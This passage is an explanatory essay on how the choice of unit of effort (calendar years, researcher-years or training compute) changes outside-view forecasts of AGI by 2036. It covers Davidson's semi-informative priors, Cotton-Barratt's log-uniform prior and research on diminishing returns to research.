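# Calendar years, researcher-years or compute: the unit of effort in outside-view forecasts of AGI

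## What it means to count effort toward AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer program, or a collection of narrower programs working together, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human can and for no more money. Researchers have pursued AGI since 1956, when a summer study at Dartmouth College founded the field of artificial intelligence, but they had not achieved it by the end of 2020. To estimate how likely the next stretch of effort is to succeed, one can measure effort in calendar years, in the work that researchers put in, or in the computation they use. Because the number of researchers and the amount of computation have both grown exponentially, the same sixteen years may contain a modest amount of new effort or a very large one, depending on the unit.

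The best-known attempt to answer with each unit in turn is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson takes the outside view, which means he reasons from the track record of similar past cases and not from a model of how engineers would build AGI. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving only the size of the inputs to AI research and the fact that AGI has not arrived. This person has never heard of a chess program or a language model and cannot guess how much of the work is done. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

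### From Laplace's rule to a more general one

The calculation starts from a problem that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed about the sunrise. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He gave equal credence to every value of that chance between 0 and 1, then updated on the N sunrises, which gives a probability of (N+1)/(N+2).

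For AGI, a trial is one unit of effort, for now one calendar year, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/(n+2) chance of success. With 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance within the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

However, the same rule applied in 1956 gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly, so the starting estimate is much too high, and it makes later estimates too high even after 64 years without AGI.

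Davidson therefore makes the starting figure an input, which he calls the first-trial probability. This is the chance of success that one assigns to the first trial before observing any failure. If it is written as 1/X, Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Another input, the number of virtual successes, determines how fast failures lower the estimated chance per trial. The name comes from treating the starting belief as a set of imaginary observations made before the real ones. Laplace's rule starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, while Davidson usually keeps the one success but uses X−1 failures.

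With 1 virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(X+n)

and the chance of at least one success within the next m trials is

m/(X−1+n+m).

The second formula follows from the first. The next trial fails with probability (X+n−1)/(X+n), the one after it with probability (X+n)/(X+n+1), and so on. Multiplying m of these fractions cancels each denominator with the next numerator, leaving (X−1+n)/(X−1+n+m) as the chance that all m trials fail. Subtracting that from one gives the second formula. Its denominator counts the imaginary failures, the real failures and the trials still to come. Setting n to zero and m to X−1 gives one half, so before any trials, the forecaster gave AGI an even chance of arriving within X−1 of them.

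Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 for the number of virtual successes, and he presents this as a judgement about which revisions look sensible. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, illustrates the effect of this choice. If the initial chance is 1/100 per year and a hundred failures follow, the estimate falls to 1/200 with 1 virtual success but only to 1/110 with 10. Davidson finds the second revision too small, since a hundred failures in a row would be somewhat surprising if the annual chance really were 1/100 (the probability is about 37%). With 0.1 virtual successes, just fifty failures would cut the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600, which he thinks is far too large a change.

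### Counting calendar years

For calendar years his central first-trial probability is 1/300. With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

16/(299+64+16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The 64 failures change this estimate only slightly. They lower the chance for a single year from 1/300 to 1/364. Without them, the sixteen-year figure would be 16/315, or 5.1%, so more than six decades without success lower it by less than one percentage point. The arithmetic therefore gives little support to the argument that AGI must be remote because researchers have tried for so long and failed. To justify a forecast well below 4%, a forecaster would have to start from the assumption, before counting any failures, that the task would take many centuries.

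That makes the 300 important, and the evidence for it is weak. Davidson estimates it from several reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that AGI might resemble. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years to complete. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he lowers the rate and settles on a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare, and if there have been two of them, they suggest a ceiling of about 1/130 a year. The data are best for notable mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year, but their relevance to AGI is the least obvious. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable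 person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

The remaining input is the start date, the year from which one counts failures. (Davidson's term is "regime start-time".) It should be a point such that failure before it says little about the chances after it. The natural choice is 1956. A case also exists for 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first came within reach of a very rich buyer, on the theory that earlier attempts had no real prospect. The formula gives these chances of AGI by 2036:

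| First-trial probability | Failures counted from 1956 | Failures counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start date affects an optimist's forecast much more than a sceptic's, because a sceptic never expected early success and so learns little from its absence.

The calendar year is a weak unit when the count starts very early, because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. If the count begins in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first settled societies, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 0.22% with X = 300. When Davidson weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast rises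 back to about 3%. These weights measure something that happens within years, so accepting them means partly giving up the calendar year as a unit.

### Two objections to the rule

Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments under Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He pointed out that the organisers of the Dartmouth study were optimistic, expecting a significant advance from ten people in two months. He also argued that the choice between days and years stops mattering once enough time has passed, and that if one rules out AGI until 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, close to Davidson's overall figure of 8%. Finally, he suspected that Davidson used the same evidence twice. We know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so the same failures would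 lower both the starting probability and the later estimate.

Davidson partly conceded the last point. He wrote that hindsight might have influenced his range for the first-trial probability, in which case the range was too conservative. He rejected the comparison with his 8%, because that figure rules out AGI only through 2020; ruling it out through 2028 lowers the figure to about 4%. His main reply was that Laplace's rule assigns 50% to the first trial however one defines a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%; with one-month trials, it is 99%. Sempere is right that the discrepancy fades, but only after so many failures that anyone using the rule would have expected AGI long before.

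A usable rule must give the same forecast when the same effort is divided into smaller trials, and the general rule does so as long as X is reset to match the new trial size. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the 299 imaginary failures become 3,588, the 64 past years become 768 months and the 16 future years become 192. The forecast is then 192/4,548, or 4.2%, the same as with years, because the ratio of future trials to past ones hasn't changed. Measuring effort in research work or computation instead of years does change that ratio, and therefore the forecast.

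Another worry is that the simple model gives every trial the same chance of success. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, since some steps have to come before others. Davidson tested this with a model in which researchers must complete ten steps in sequence. The annual chance starts far lower than in the simple model and overtakes it after about fifty years, and from then on the two agree to within a factor of about two. The agreement depends on holding the chance of success in the first century fixed and making no claim about how many steps remain. Such a claim can change the estimate sharply. If one knew that three independent pieces were still missing, each with Laplace's 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of all three arriving by then would be 0.8%. The person in isolation cannot know how many pieces are missing, though someone who has followed the field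 might claim to.

### Three definitions of a trial

Davidson runs the same machinery with each of these as the trial:

- one calendar year of sustained research on AI;
- a 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year and the total covers all such work done to date;
- a 1% rise in the largest training compute, that is, in the greatest amount of computation that anyone has yet used to develop a single AI system.

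He counts percentage increases in researcher-years and training compute because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires. His central estimates for AGI by the end of 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with training compute. The last two are higher because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computation to grow fast, which means more trials before 2036. The compute figure is also higher partly because he used a later start date.

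All three are priors, or starting beliefs to be revised on evidence the calculation leaves out. Davidson expected some of that evidence to lower his probabilities and some to raise them. The distance between the AI systems of 2020 and AGI was a reason to lower the probability for the next few years, while surveys of experts gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his own. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which estimates how much computation a transformative system might need, was also slightly higher.

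The passage of time is the easiest thing to add. Each further year without AGI turns one future trial into a past failure. A reader who rules out AGI through the end of 2025 therefore counts 69 failures and has 11 trials left, and the calendar-year figure for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 11/379, or 2.9%. That revision would be the same however much AI systems had improved in those five years.

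## Equal amounts or equal percentages of effort

A forecaster who counts researcher-years must decide how much work counts as one trial. If each additional researcher-year is a trial, equal amounts of work have equal chances of success. If each 1% rise in the cumulative total is a trial, a field that has done a million researcher-years must do ten thousand more to complete the next trial. The same choice arises for computation, and it can change the forecast by a factor of ten, much more than the choice between counting researcher-years and counting computation.

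### Equal amounts

After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(X−1+n+m). When trials are fixed amounts of work and the record of failure is long, n is much larger than X, and the chance is close to m/(n+m). Let k be the factor by which cumulative effort grows over the forecast period, so that n+m equals kn. The chance of success is then about

1 − 1/k.

Doubling the total gives a 50% chance and a tenfold rise gives 90%, whatever the task.

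If cumulative researcher-years grow by 11% a year, they grow by a factor of 1.11^16, or about 5.3, over sixteen years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 81%. Davidson got 71% when he applied Laplace's rule to single researcher-years, which corresponds to growth by a factor of about 3.4. The result is stranger when effort is measured in computation, because if the cumulative total grows fivefold a year, the chance of AGI next year is 80%.

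A forecaster using this rule would have given AGI the same 80% chance of arriving last year and the year before, and it did not arrive. Under the rule, ten such failures in a row have a probability of about one in ten million. The forecast for the eleventh year is still 80%, because four-fifths of all computation to date took place in the latest year and far more will take place in the next.

Starting from a lower first-trial probability only delays the problem. Take a forecaster who at the outset gives even odds that AGI needs more than M researcher-years, and let the total grow by 11% a year. The chance of AGI in the coming year depends on how much work researchers have already done:

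| Researcher-years so far | Chance of AGI in the next year |
|---|---|
| M/100 | 0.1% |
| M/10 | 1.0% |
| M | 5.2% |
| 10M | 9.1% |
| 100M | 9.8% |

Each row comes about 22 years after the one above it. Davidson objects to both the climb and the levelling off. The climb gives an 82% chance that AGI arrives within one particular 44-year period, and he sees no good reason to think the fiftieth year of research much more promising than the thirtieth or the seventieth. The levelling off means that after a thousand or even a million years of exponentially growing effort without success, the forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the next year.

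### The log-uniform prior

Counting effort in equal amounts assumes that we roughly know how big the task is. With 1 virtual success, the calculation gives a 52% chance that the effort required lies within one order of magnitude, between M/3.2 and 3.2M, whatever the value of M. With 0.5 virtual successes, the most likely order of magnitude still has a 41% chance of containing the effort required.

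In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a test that such a belief fails. He was asking how to prioritise work on problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture or producing a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but one can estimate what it would cost. He treats the difficulty of a problem as a threshold, D, and assumes that people solve the problem as soon as they have spent D resources on it. As a rough standard, someone doesn't know the order of magnitude of D if they give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing it.

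A person this uncertain must spread their belief widely over the logarithm of D, probably in a smooth curve with one peak. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating the curve as flat over the range that matters. This log-uniform prior gives every tenfold range of difficulty the same probability. He admits it is crude, since a curve that is flat everywhere cannot have a total probability of one. In his illustration, though, the flat line is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

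To turn this into a forecast, let a and b be the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. The chance that D lies below some amount z is ln(z/a)/ln(b/a), so the chance that it lies between x and kx is ln k/ln(b/a). If people have already spent x without success, D must be above x, and the prior probability of that was ln(b/x)/ln(b/a). Dividing one by the other gives the chance of success as effort rises from x to kx:

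ln k / ln(b/x),

provided that kx is no greater than b. The lower limit has dropped out. Before work begins, every doubling of effort within the range adds the same chance of success, which is what it means for expected returns to be logarithmic.

The two earlier forecasts now look like this:

| Upper limit, as a multiple of effort so far | Researcher-years, 16 years at 11% growth | Computation, one year of fivefold growth |
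|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 23% |
| 1 million | 12% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 8% | 8% |
| Equal amounts, no upper limit | 81% | 80% |

With equal percentages, the probability of AGI depends heavily on an upper limit that nobody knows, but even the lowest limit in the table gives less than half the probability that equal amounts give. The failure to reach AGI so far is also no longer extremely improbable. With an upper limit a million times the computation used so far, the forecaster would have given a 46% chance that the last ten years of fivefold annual growth would pass without AGI.

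However, the log-uniform prior makes success more likely after each failure, because effort moves closer to the upper limit. If effort grows fivefold each year and the limit is a million times current effort, AGI becomes certain within nine years. Davidson's formula has no such deadline, and each failure lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds. He recommends the log-uniform prior only to people who are confident about an upper limit, because his own formula handles one badly. For example, someone might know that AGI needs at least 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) and be 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, Davidson's formula gives more than a 50% chance that 10^23 FLOP is enough. A log-uniform prior that puts the same 90% between 10^20 and 10^40 gives about 14%.

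The equal-amounts forecast could also represent ignorance. Cotton-Barratt considers someone who has no idea of the scale of the problem. After z units of failed effort, their belief follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success from one more unit is α/z. The constant α controls how quickly the probability of very high difficulties falls. For a log-uniform prior with upper limit b, the chance is 1/(z ln(b/z)), so both chances are roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

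Davidson found by simulation that his formula approaches a Pareto distribution after many failures, with α equal to the number of virtual successes. Counting in equal amounts with 1 virtual success therefore means setting α to 1. A log-uniform prior with an upper limit a million times current effort behaves, for the next unit of work, as though α were 0.07. The disagreement is over the size of α, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is hard to settle by reasoning alone. He hopes to estimate it from a broad class of already solved problems. Davidson sometimes halves the number of virtual successes, but this lowers the 81% forecast only to 57%, which is still too high to justify counting in equal amounts.

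### Davidson's three definitions

In an appendix, Davidson compares three ways to count research work:

| One trial | New trials in a given year | Trend if the number of researchers grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Proportional to the number of researchers | Rises ever faster |
| 1% of the researchers working in a given year | Proportional to the logarithm of their number | Rises in a straight line |
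| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | Proportional to the rise in the logarithm of the total | Constant |

Counting 1% of each year's researchers allows for some wasted effort when many people work at once. A doubling from ten researchers to twenty adds as many trials per year as a doubling from ten thousand to twenty thousand. But this method counts each year separately, so earlier work never makes the next discovery harder. Davidson thinks the resulting forecasts look plausible but finds less theoretical basis for them.

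Uncertainty about the order of magnitude isn't his only reason for preferring percentage rises in the cumulative total. He also thinks each 1% advance in technology is about as much real progress as the last. If equal amounts of technological progress had equal chances of producing AGI, each 1% advance would be more likely to produce it than the one before, and his impression is that impressive breakthroughs haven't become more frequent with each 1%. A standard economic model of research then turns equal percentages of technology into equal percentages of research work. His impression is weak evidence for a choice that can move a forecast from 81% to 8%. The stronger reason to reject equal amounts is that they lead to forecasts nobody would accept after seeing them fail.

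Davidson acknowledges that his choice ignores any benefit from spreading the same research over more years. He also acknowledges that none of his three definitions counts a sudden influx of researchers as evidence that earlier work went well, though people often join a field for that reason. He notes that one could keep some weight on single researcher-years without staying optimistic forever, by mixing them with other definitions and moving weight away from whichever ones predicted AGI sooner.

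### Steady growth turns effort back into time

If cumulative effort grows at a steady annual rate g, the number of 1% rises in a year is

ln(1+g)/ln(1.01).

This expression doesn't depend on the date. Growth of 4.3% a year gives 4.2 trials every year, and growth of 11% gives 10.5. A field in steady exponential growth therefore gets the same number of trials each year, however large it has become, so its effort measured in trials is proportional to calendar time.

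Call the number of trials per year c. As with the switch from years to months, the 299 imaginary failures grow in step with the real ones, to 299c, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is still

16c/(299c+64c+16c) = 16/379,

or 4.2%. Someone who switches from years to researcher-years in a field with ordinary growth has changed nothing.

The forecasts separate when growth is not ordinary. The figure of 1/300 comes from other research projects, whose workforces were usually growing too. If effort in AI grows faster than it did in those projects, one calendar year of AI research contains more than one typical year's worth of trials. Let r be that ratio. The forecast becomes

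16r/(299+80r).

With r at 2, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.0%. Davidson puts typical growth at 4.3% and the growth of AI research at 11%, so r is about 2.5 and the chance rises to about 8%. His prior also passes Cotton-Barratt's test. At 4.3% a year, a tenfold rise in the total takes about 55 years, and the first such rise has only a 15% chance of producing AGI.

However large r becomes, this formula cannot give a forecast above 16/80, or 20%, which is also the figure from Laplace's rule with calendar years. Fast growth adds trials before 2036, but it also adds failures before 2020 if the field has grown at the same rate since 1956. A forecast above 20% requires either accelerating growth or a reason to start counting failures later.

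A change in the growth rate can therefore matter as much as the rate itself. If AI research had grown at the typical rate until 2020 and at twice that rate afterwards, the forecast would be 32/395, or 8.1%, compared with 7.0% if it had always grown at the doubled rate. A slowdown lowers the forecast, but only gradually, because after a long period of 11% growth, all past research equals only about ten years of work at the latest level. Sixteen more years with no growth in staff would still multiply the total by 2.6 and provide about 95 trials, compared with 168 if growth had continued.

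Over longer periods, the units give very different answers. Davidson imagines the number of researchers growing by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then staying constant. From then on, each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last. He calculates a 41% chance that AGI would still not exist after 1.2 million years of effort. Counting calendar years gives the same outcome a chance of about 1 in 4,000.

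### Evidence for logarithmic returns

If research has logarithmic returns, exponentially growing resources should produce results at a steady rate. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt reports that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in science in 1978, with the number of first-rate discoveries growing linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States appear to follow a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt notes that having found the easy drugs first may not be the only reason drug companies are slowing down.

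Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that supports logarithmic returns in mature fields but finds that output in young fields grows with the square root of effort. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors as a share of all contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts how well that measures progress. The difference would matter if AI research is still a young field. If equal amounts of output carry equal chances of AGI and output grows with the square root of effort, the forecast for 2036 would be 1 − 1/√5.3, or 57%.

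Cotton-Barratt gives a simple explanation for why a whole field might show logarithmic returns. If the difficulty of the field's problems is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and researchers solve the easy ones first, then each doubling of total effort yields about the same benefit. The pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when the problems are too similar in difficulty. In one of his examples, researchers work in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would imply. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

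His explanation also requires that no single discovery be far more valuable than all the others, but AGI would be. The history of science may therefore give us reason to expect a steady flow of results from AI research, but we need a separate argument that each result is equally likely to be AGI. For a single problem, Cotton-Barratt relies instead on the forecaster not knowing how hard it is.

### Ignorance cannot choose the unit

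Ignorance alone cannot settle the forecast, because treating every possible amount of effort as equally likely gives different results depending on how one measures effort. Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive within the first hundred years of research, that cumulative researcher-years grow by 11% a year, and that we know nothing else. If every year is equally likely, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the second half of the century. If every researcher-year is equally likely, the chance is 99.5%, and half of the probability falls in the last seven years.

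One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly counted people instead of years. Someone wondering when AGI will arrive might regard themselves as a random member of everyone who wonders about it between the birth of the idea and its success. If the number of such people grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. For a forecaster in 2020, treating the present as a random year between 1956 and AGI's arrival would suggest waiting about another 64 years. With the same facts about AI, treating oneself as a random observer, with the number of observers growing by 11% a year, would suggest waiting less than seven.

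A log-uniform prior avoids part of this problem. It stays log-uniform if we convert researcher-years into researcher-hours, or into any quantity that grows as a fixed power of researcher-years. But it doesn't stay log-uniform if we convert to calendar time. If cumulative researcher-years grow exponentially, a prior that is flat over their logarithm is flat over calendar years, not over the logarithm of calendar years. A forecaster must therefore decide which quantity they are ignorant enough about to give it a log-uniform prior.

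This decision matters for Davidson's own calendar-year prior, which fails the 30% test when we apply the test to years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gives a 52% chance that AGI requires between 95 and 945 years of research. The prior is still defensible if past technologies are better evidence of how many years ambitious projects take than of how much work they need. Davidson's eleven examples have dates, for instance, but he didn't collect the number of researcher-years behind each one. In that case, the choice of unit has to be justified with evidence about past projects rather than an appeal to ignorance.

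### When the difficulty is partly known

Cotton-Barratt's argument applies when people have very little idea how difficult a project is, and he also describes cases in which they know more. For example, a project may combine a step of unknown difficulty with routine work that will certainly take 1,000 units of effort. If the unknown step is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 1 unit and 1 million, it has a 50% chance of needing less than 1,000. The whole project therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort. A log-uniform prior over the whole project would give about a 5% chance of success during that doubling.

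Alternatively, people may already know a slow method that would take 100,000 units of effort, and be unsure only whether a quicker one exists. Returns are then roughly logarithmic at first, but a large part of the probability falls at the point where the slow method would succeed. For AGI, the usual candidate is a computer search on the scale of biological evolution, which is more relevant when effort is measured in computation. A problem may also be impossible, and neither a Pareto distribution nor a log-uniform prior with a fixed upper limit allows for that unless the forecaster sets aside some probability for it.

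The most common kind of partial knowledge is that success is not close. Cotton-Barratt gives almost no chance that spending another $100 on fusion today will solve the problem today, even if a smooth curve implies otherwise. He argues that this matters little when deciding whether to fund research, since that decision depends on what extra work would change over a much longer period. But it matters a great deal when forecasting AGI by a particular date. The lower limit dropped out of the log-uniform formula only because effort had already passed it. If AGI needed at least ten times the researcher-years done by 2020, then at 11% growth the total would not reach that level until about 2042, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be zero.

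## Diminishing returns and the case for researcher-years

AI advances because people think of ideas and test them, so a year in which ten thousand people do this should produce more progress towards AGI than a year in which one hundred do. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth study planned for ten people. By one count that Davidson cites, 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. The calendar-year forecast gives 1956 and 2019 the same weight.

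Counting researcher-years corrects this but leaves open how much more the busier year should count. Davidson answers that question with a standard equation from growth economics.

### The Jones equation

In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, technology improved at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people doing research, so twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and he proposed a modified model. Davidson applies its central equation to AI:

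dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is its increase per year, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ converts research into units of technology. The factor A^φ is the effect of past progress on present research. If φ is positive, existing technology makes researchers more productive, as when better programming tools speed up later work. If φ is negative, past progress makes them less productive, perhaps because the remaining discoveries are harder. If φ is zero, a researcher adds the same amount to A whatever its level.

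Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L A^(φ−1). When φ equals 1, A drops out and growth is proportional to the number of researchers, as in the older models. In that case, if the number of researchers grew by 4.3% a year and technology started out improving by 2% a year, it would be improving by 16% a year after 50 years. But in the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. Jones therefore restricts φ to values below 1.

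If φ is below 1, each further 1% of progress takes more work than the last, though researchers may still achieve as much or more in absolute terms. With φ at 0.5, for example, a hundredfold rise in A lets each researcher add ten times as much to A, but the percentage increase is a tenth of what it was.

To find the effect of all past work, move the A terms to one side, which gives A^(−φ) dA = δ L dt, and add up both sides over time. The right side becomes δR, where R is cumulative researcher-years. The left side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1−φ), if A started near zero. Rearranging gives

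A = k R^m, where m = 1/(1−φ)

and k is a constant. Technology is a power of cumulative research. A 1% rise in R multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether the field has done a thousand researcher-years or a million. The exponent m measures the returns to research:

| φ | m | Effect on A of doubling cumulative research |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32 times |

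This determines how much more the busier year should count. If a field has already had a million researcher-years of work, ten thousand researchers add 1% to the total in a year and one hundred add 0.01%, so the busier year counts a hundred times as much. If the field has had only a thousand researcher-years, ten thousand researchers multiply the total by eleven, which is equivalent to 241 successive rises of 1%. One hundred researchers add 10%, equivalent to 9.6 such rises. The busier year then counts only 25 times as much, because the remaining discoveries become harder during the year.

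The equation doesn't account for any loss of output per person when more people work at once. Raising L to a power between 0 and 1 accounts for that loss. This changes m, but A is still a power of R as long as the number of researchers grows exponentially.

### From progress to a chance of AGI

The Jones equation describes how technology advances and contains no probabilities. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% rise in the level of technology, A, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% of added research raises A by the same percentage, so under this assumption it also brings the same chance of AGI.

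The assumption rests on his uncertainty about the size of the task and his impression of past progress, not on Jones or growth data, so a forecaster could accept the equation and reject the assumption. If instead equal amounts of A had equal chances of producing AGI, the 81% forecast from counting single researcher-years would hold only if m were 1. If m were 2, the forecast would be 96%, so it would depend on m, which economists can barely measure for AI.

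When the percentages are equal, m appears to have no effect. Davidson doesn't need a value for it, because he sets the chance per 1% of research by comparing AI's growth rate with that of a typical field.

However, this comparison works only if 1% more research takes AI as far towards AGI as it takes a typical field towards its own ambitious goal. If AI research has twice the typical returns, each year contains twice as many steps of progress as Davidson counts, and his forecast for 2036 rises from about 8% to 11%, while with half the typical returns it falls to 5%. Evidence about returns could improve a count of researcher-years, but only if one could measure progress towards AGI and towards, say, nuclear fusion on a common scale.

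### Chips, crops and medicine

The main evidence that φ is below 1 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity, so they calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. As the blog Nintil describes the approach, they take measures that are advancing as usual and work out how much research effort it takes to keep them advancing, rather than debating whether progress has stalled.

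Computer chips are their best-known case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year, compounded continuously. Sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so the percentage growth per researcher fell by the same factor.

The same figures imply very high returns in the sense of the Jones equation, despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity. Research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 6.7% a year. If cumulative research grew at that rate too, m is 35/6.7, or about 5.2, and each doubling of research multiplied the number of transistors by about 37. The corresponding φ is 0.81. Chip researchers were adding far more transistors per person in 2014 than in 1971, even though each further 1% increase took more researchers.

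Bloom and colleagues also studied crop yields and medical research. In medicine, they measured output by the years of life saved through lower death rates from particular diseases. Research productivity for heart disease and various cancers fell by factors ranging from 1.2 to 25.3. For the United States as a whole, they concluded that research effort must double every 13 years to maintain the same rate of economic growth. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by Nintil, applied the method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

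The 4.3% growth rate that Davidson treats as typical also comes from this work. It is the average yearly growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014, and it implies that research effort doubles about every 16 years. To keep economic growth constant, research effort would have had to double every 13 years, which requires growth of about 5.3% a year. US research grew more slowly than that, so economic growth must have declined. The record therefore fits a φ below 1 even better than if economic growth had been steady.

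The 4.3% figure is less secure as an estimate of how quickly a typical research field grows, because large fields dominate a national total. Davidson notes that the average could come from a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%. When he substitutes 8.6%, the high end of the growth rates for the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, his probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 5%.

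### Objections to the measure

The result for chips depends on what one counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as raising the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues try the alternative, in which each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The yearly increase in transistors was 1,155,546 times greater in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. By this definition, the same data imply that productivity rose by a factor of 64,197 instead of falling by a factor of 18.

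Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is convenient, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, raises the similar question of why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

This objection damages the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it does much less damage to the Jones equation, because the number of transistors rose roughly as the fifth power of cumulative research under either definition. Guzey and colleagues are disputing whether to value progress by the percentage or by the amount. Later researchers are vastly more productive than earlier ones if each added transistor has the same value, but less productive if each added 1% has the same value. Forecasters have to make the same choice about the chance of AGI, as Davidson does in his second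 assumption, and data on chips cannot settle it.

Guzey and colleagues also find that the definition changes between cases. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life instead of percentages, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Crop yields have too, but there they count percentages. A yield that rises by the same amount every year has a falling percentage growth rate, so measured productivity would fall even if the number of researchers never changed. In medicine, counting percentages gives a 1.9-fold fall in productivity. If each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, as Guzey and colleagues think more reasonable, productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

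When analysts define output to match the historical trend, measured output is steady by construction, so research productivity must fall by the same factor as the number of researchers rises. The eighteenfold fall in productivity for chips follows directly from the eighteenfold rise in researchers, and would have been the same if chips had improved at half the speed.

A further objection is that diminishing returns in a narrow field may not reflect progress more broadly. Someone studying computing a century ago could have found sharply diminishing returns in mechanical gears or relays just before better technologies replaced them. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Bloom agrees that individual areas slow down and says the question is whether enough new ones appear. He and his co-authors therefore turn to economy-wide total factor productivity, the part of economic output that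 the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain. Guzey and colleagues consider this a terrible measure of innovation.

AI researchers have replaced their main methods several times, so the field may resemble the whole economy more than it resembles a single line of chips. If so, a count of researcher-years should include work on every approach, even abandoned ones, and estimates based on a single approach may understate the returns.

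A more basic problem with inferring φ from trends is that any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period will fit a power law, whether or not one causes the other. As long as research grows and technology improves steadily, the formula will give a φ below 1. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which research sped up or slowed down for reasons unrelated to technological progress, and progress then did the same.

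### Returns to research on AI software

For AI, researchers usually estimate returns by treating A as the efficiency of software. If better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI defines the returns (the exponent m from the Jones equation) as 1 if doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples it.

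*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates it for several kinds of software, including chess, image recognition, SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints. The ranges below are 90% intervals, and the figures for a doubling are calculated from them.

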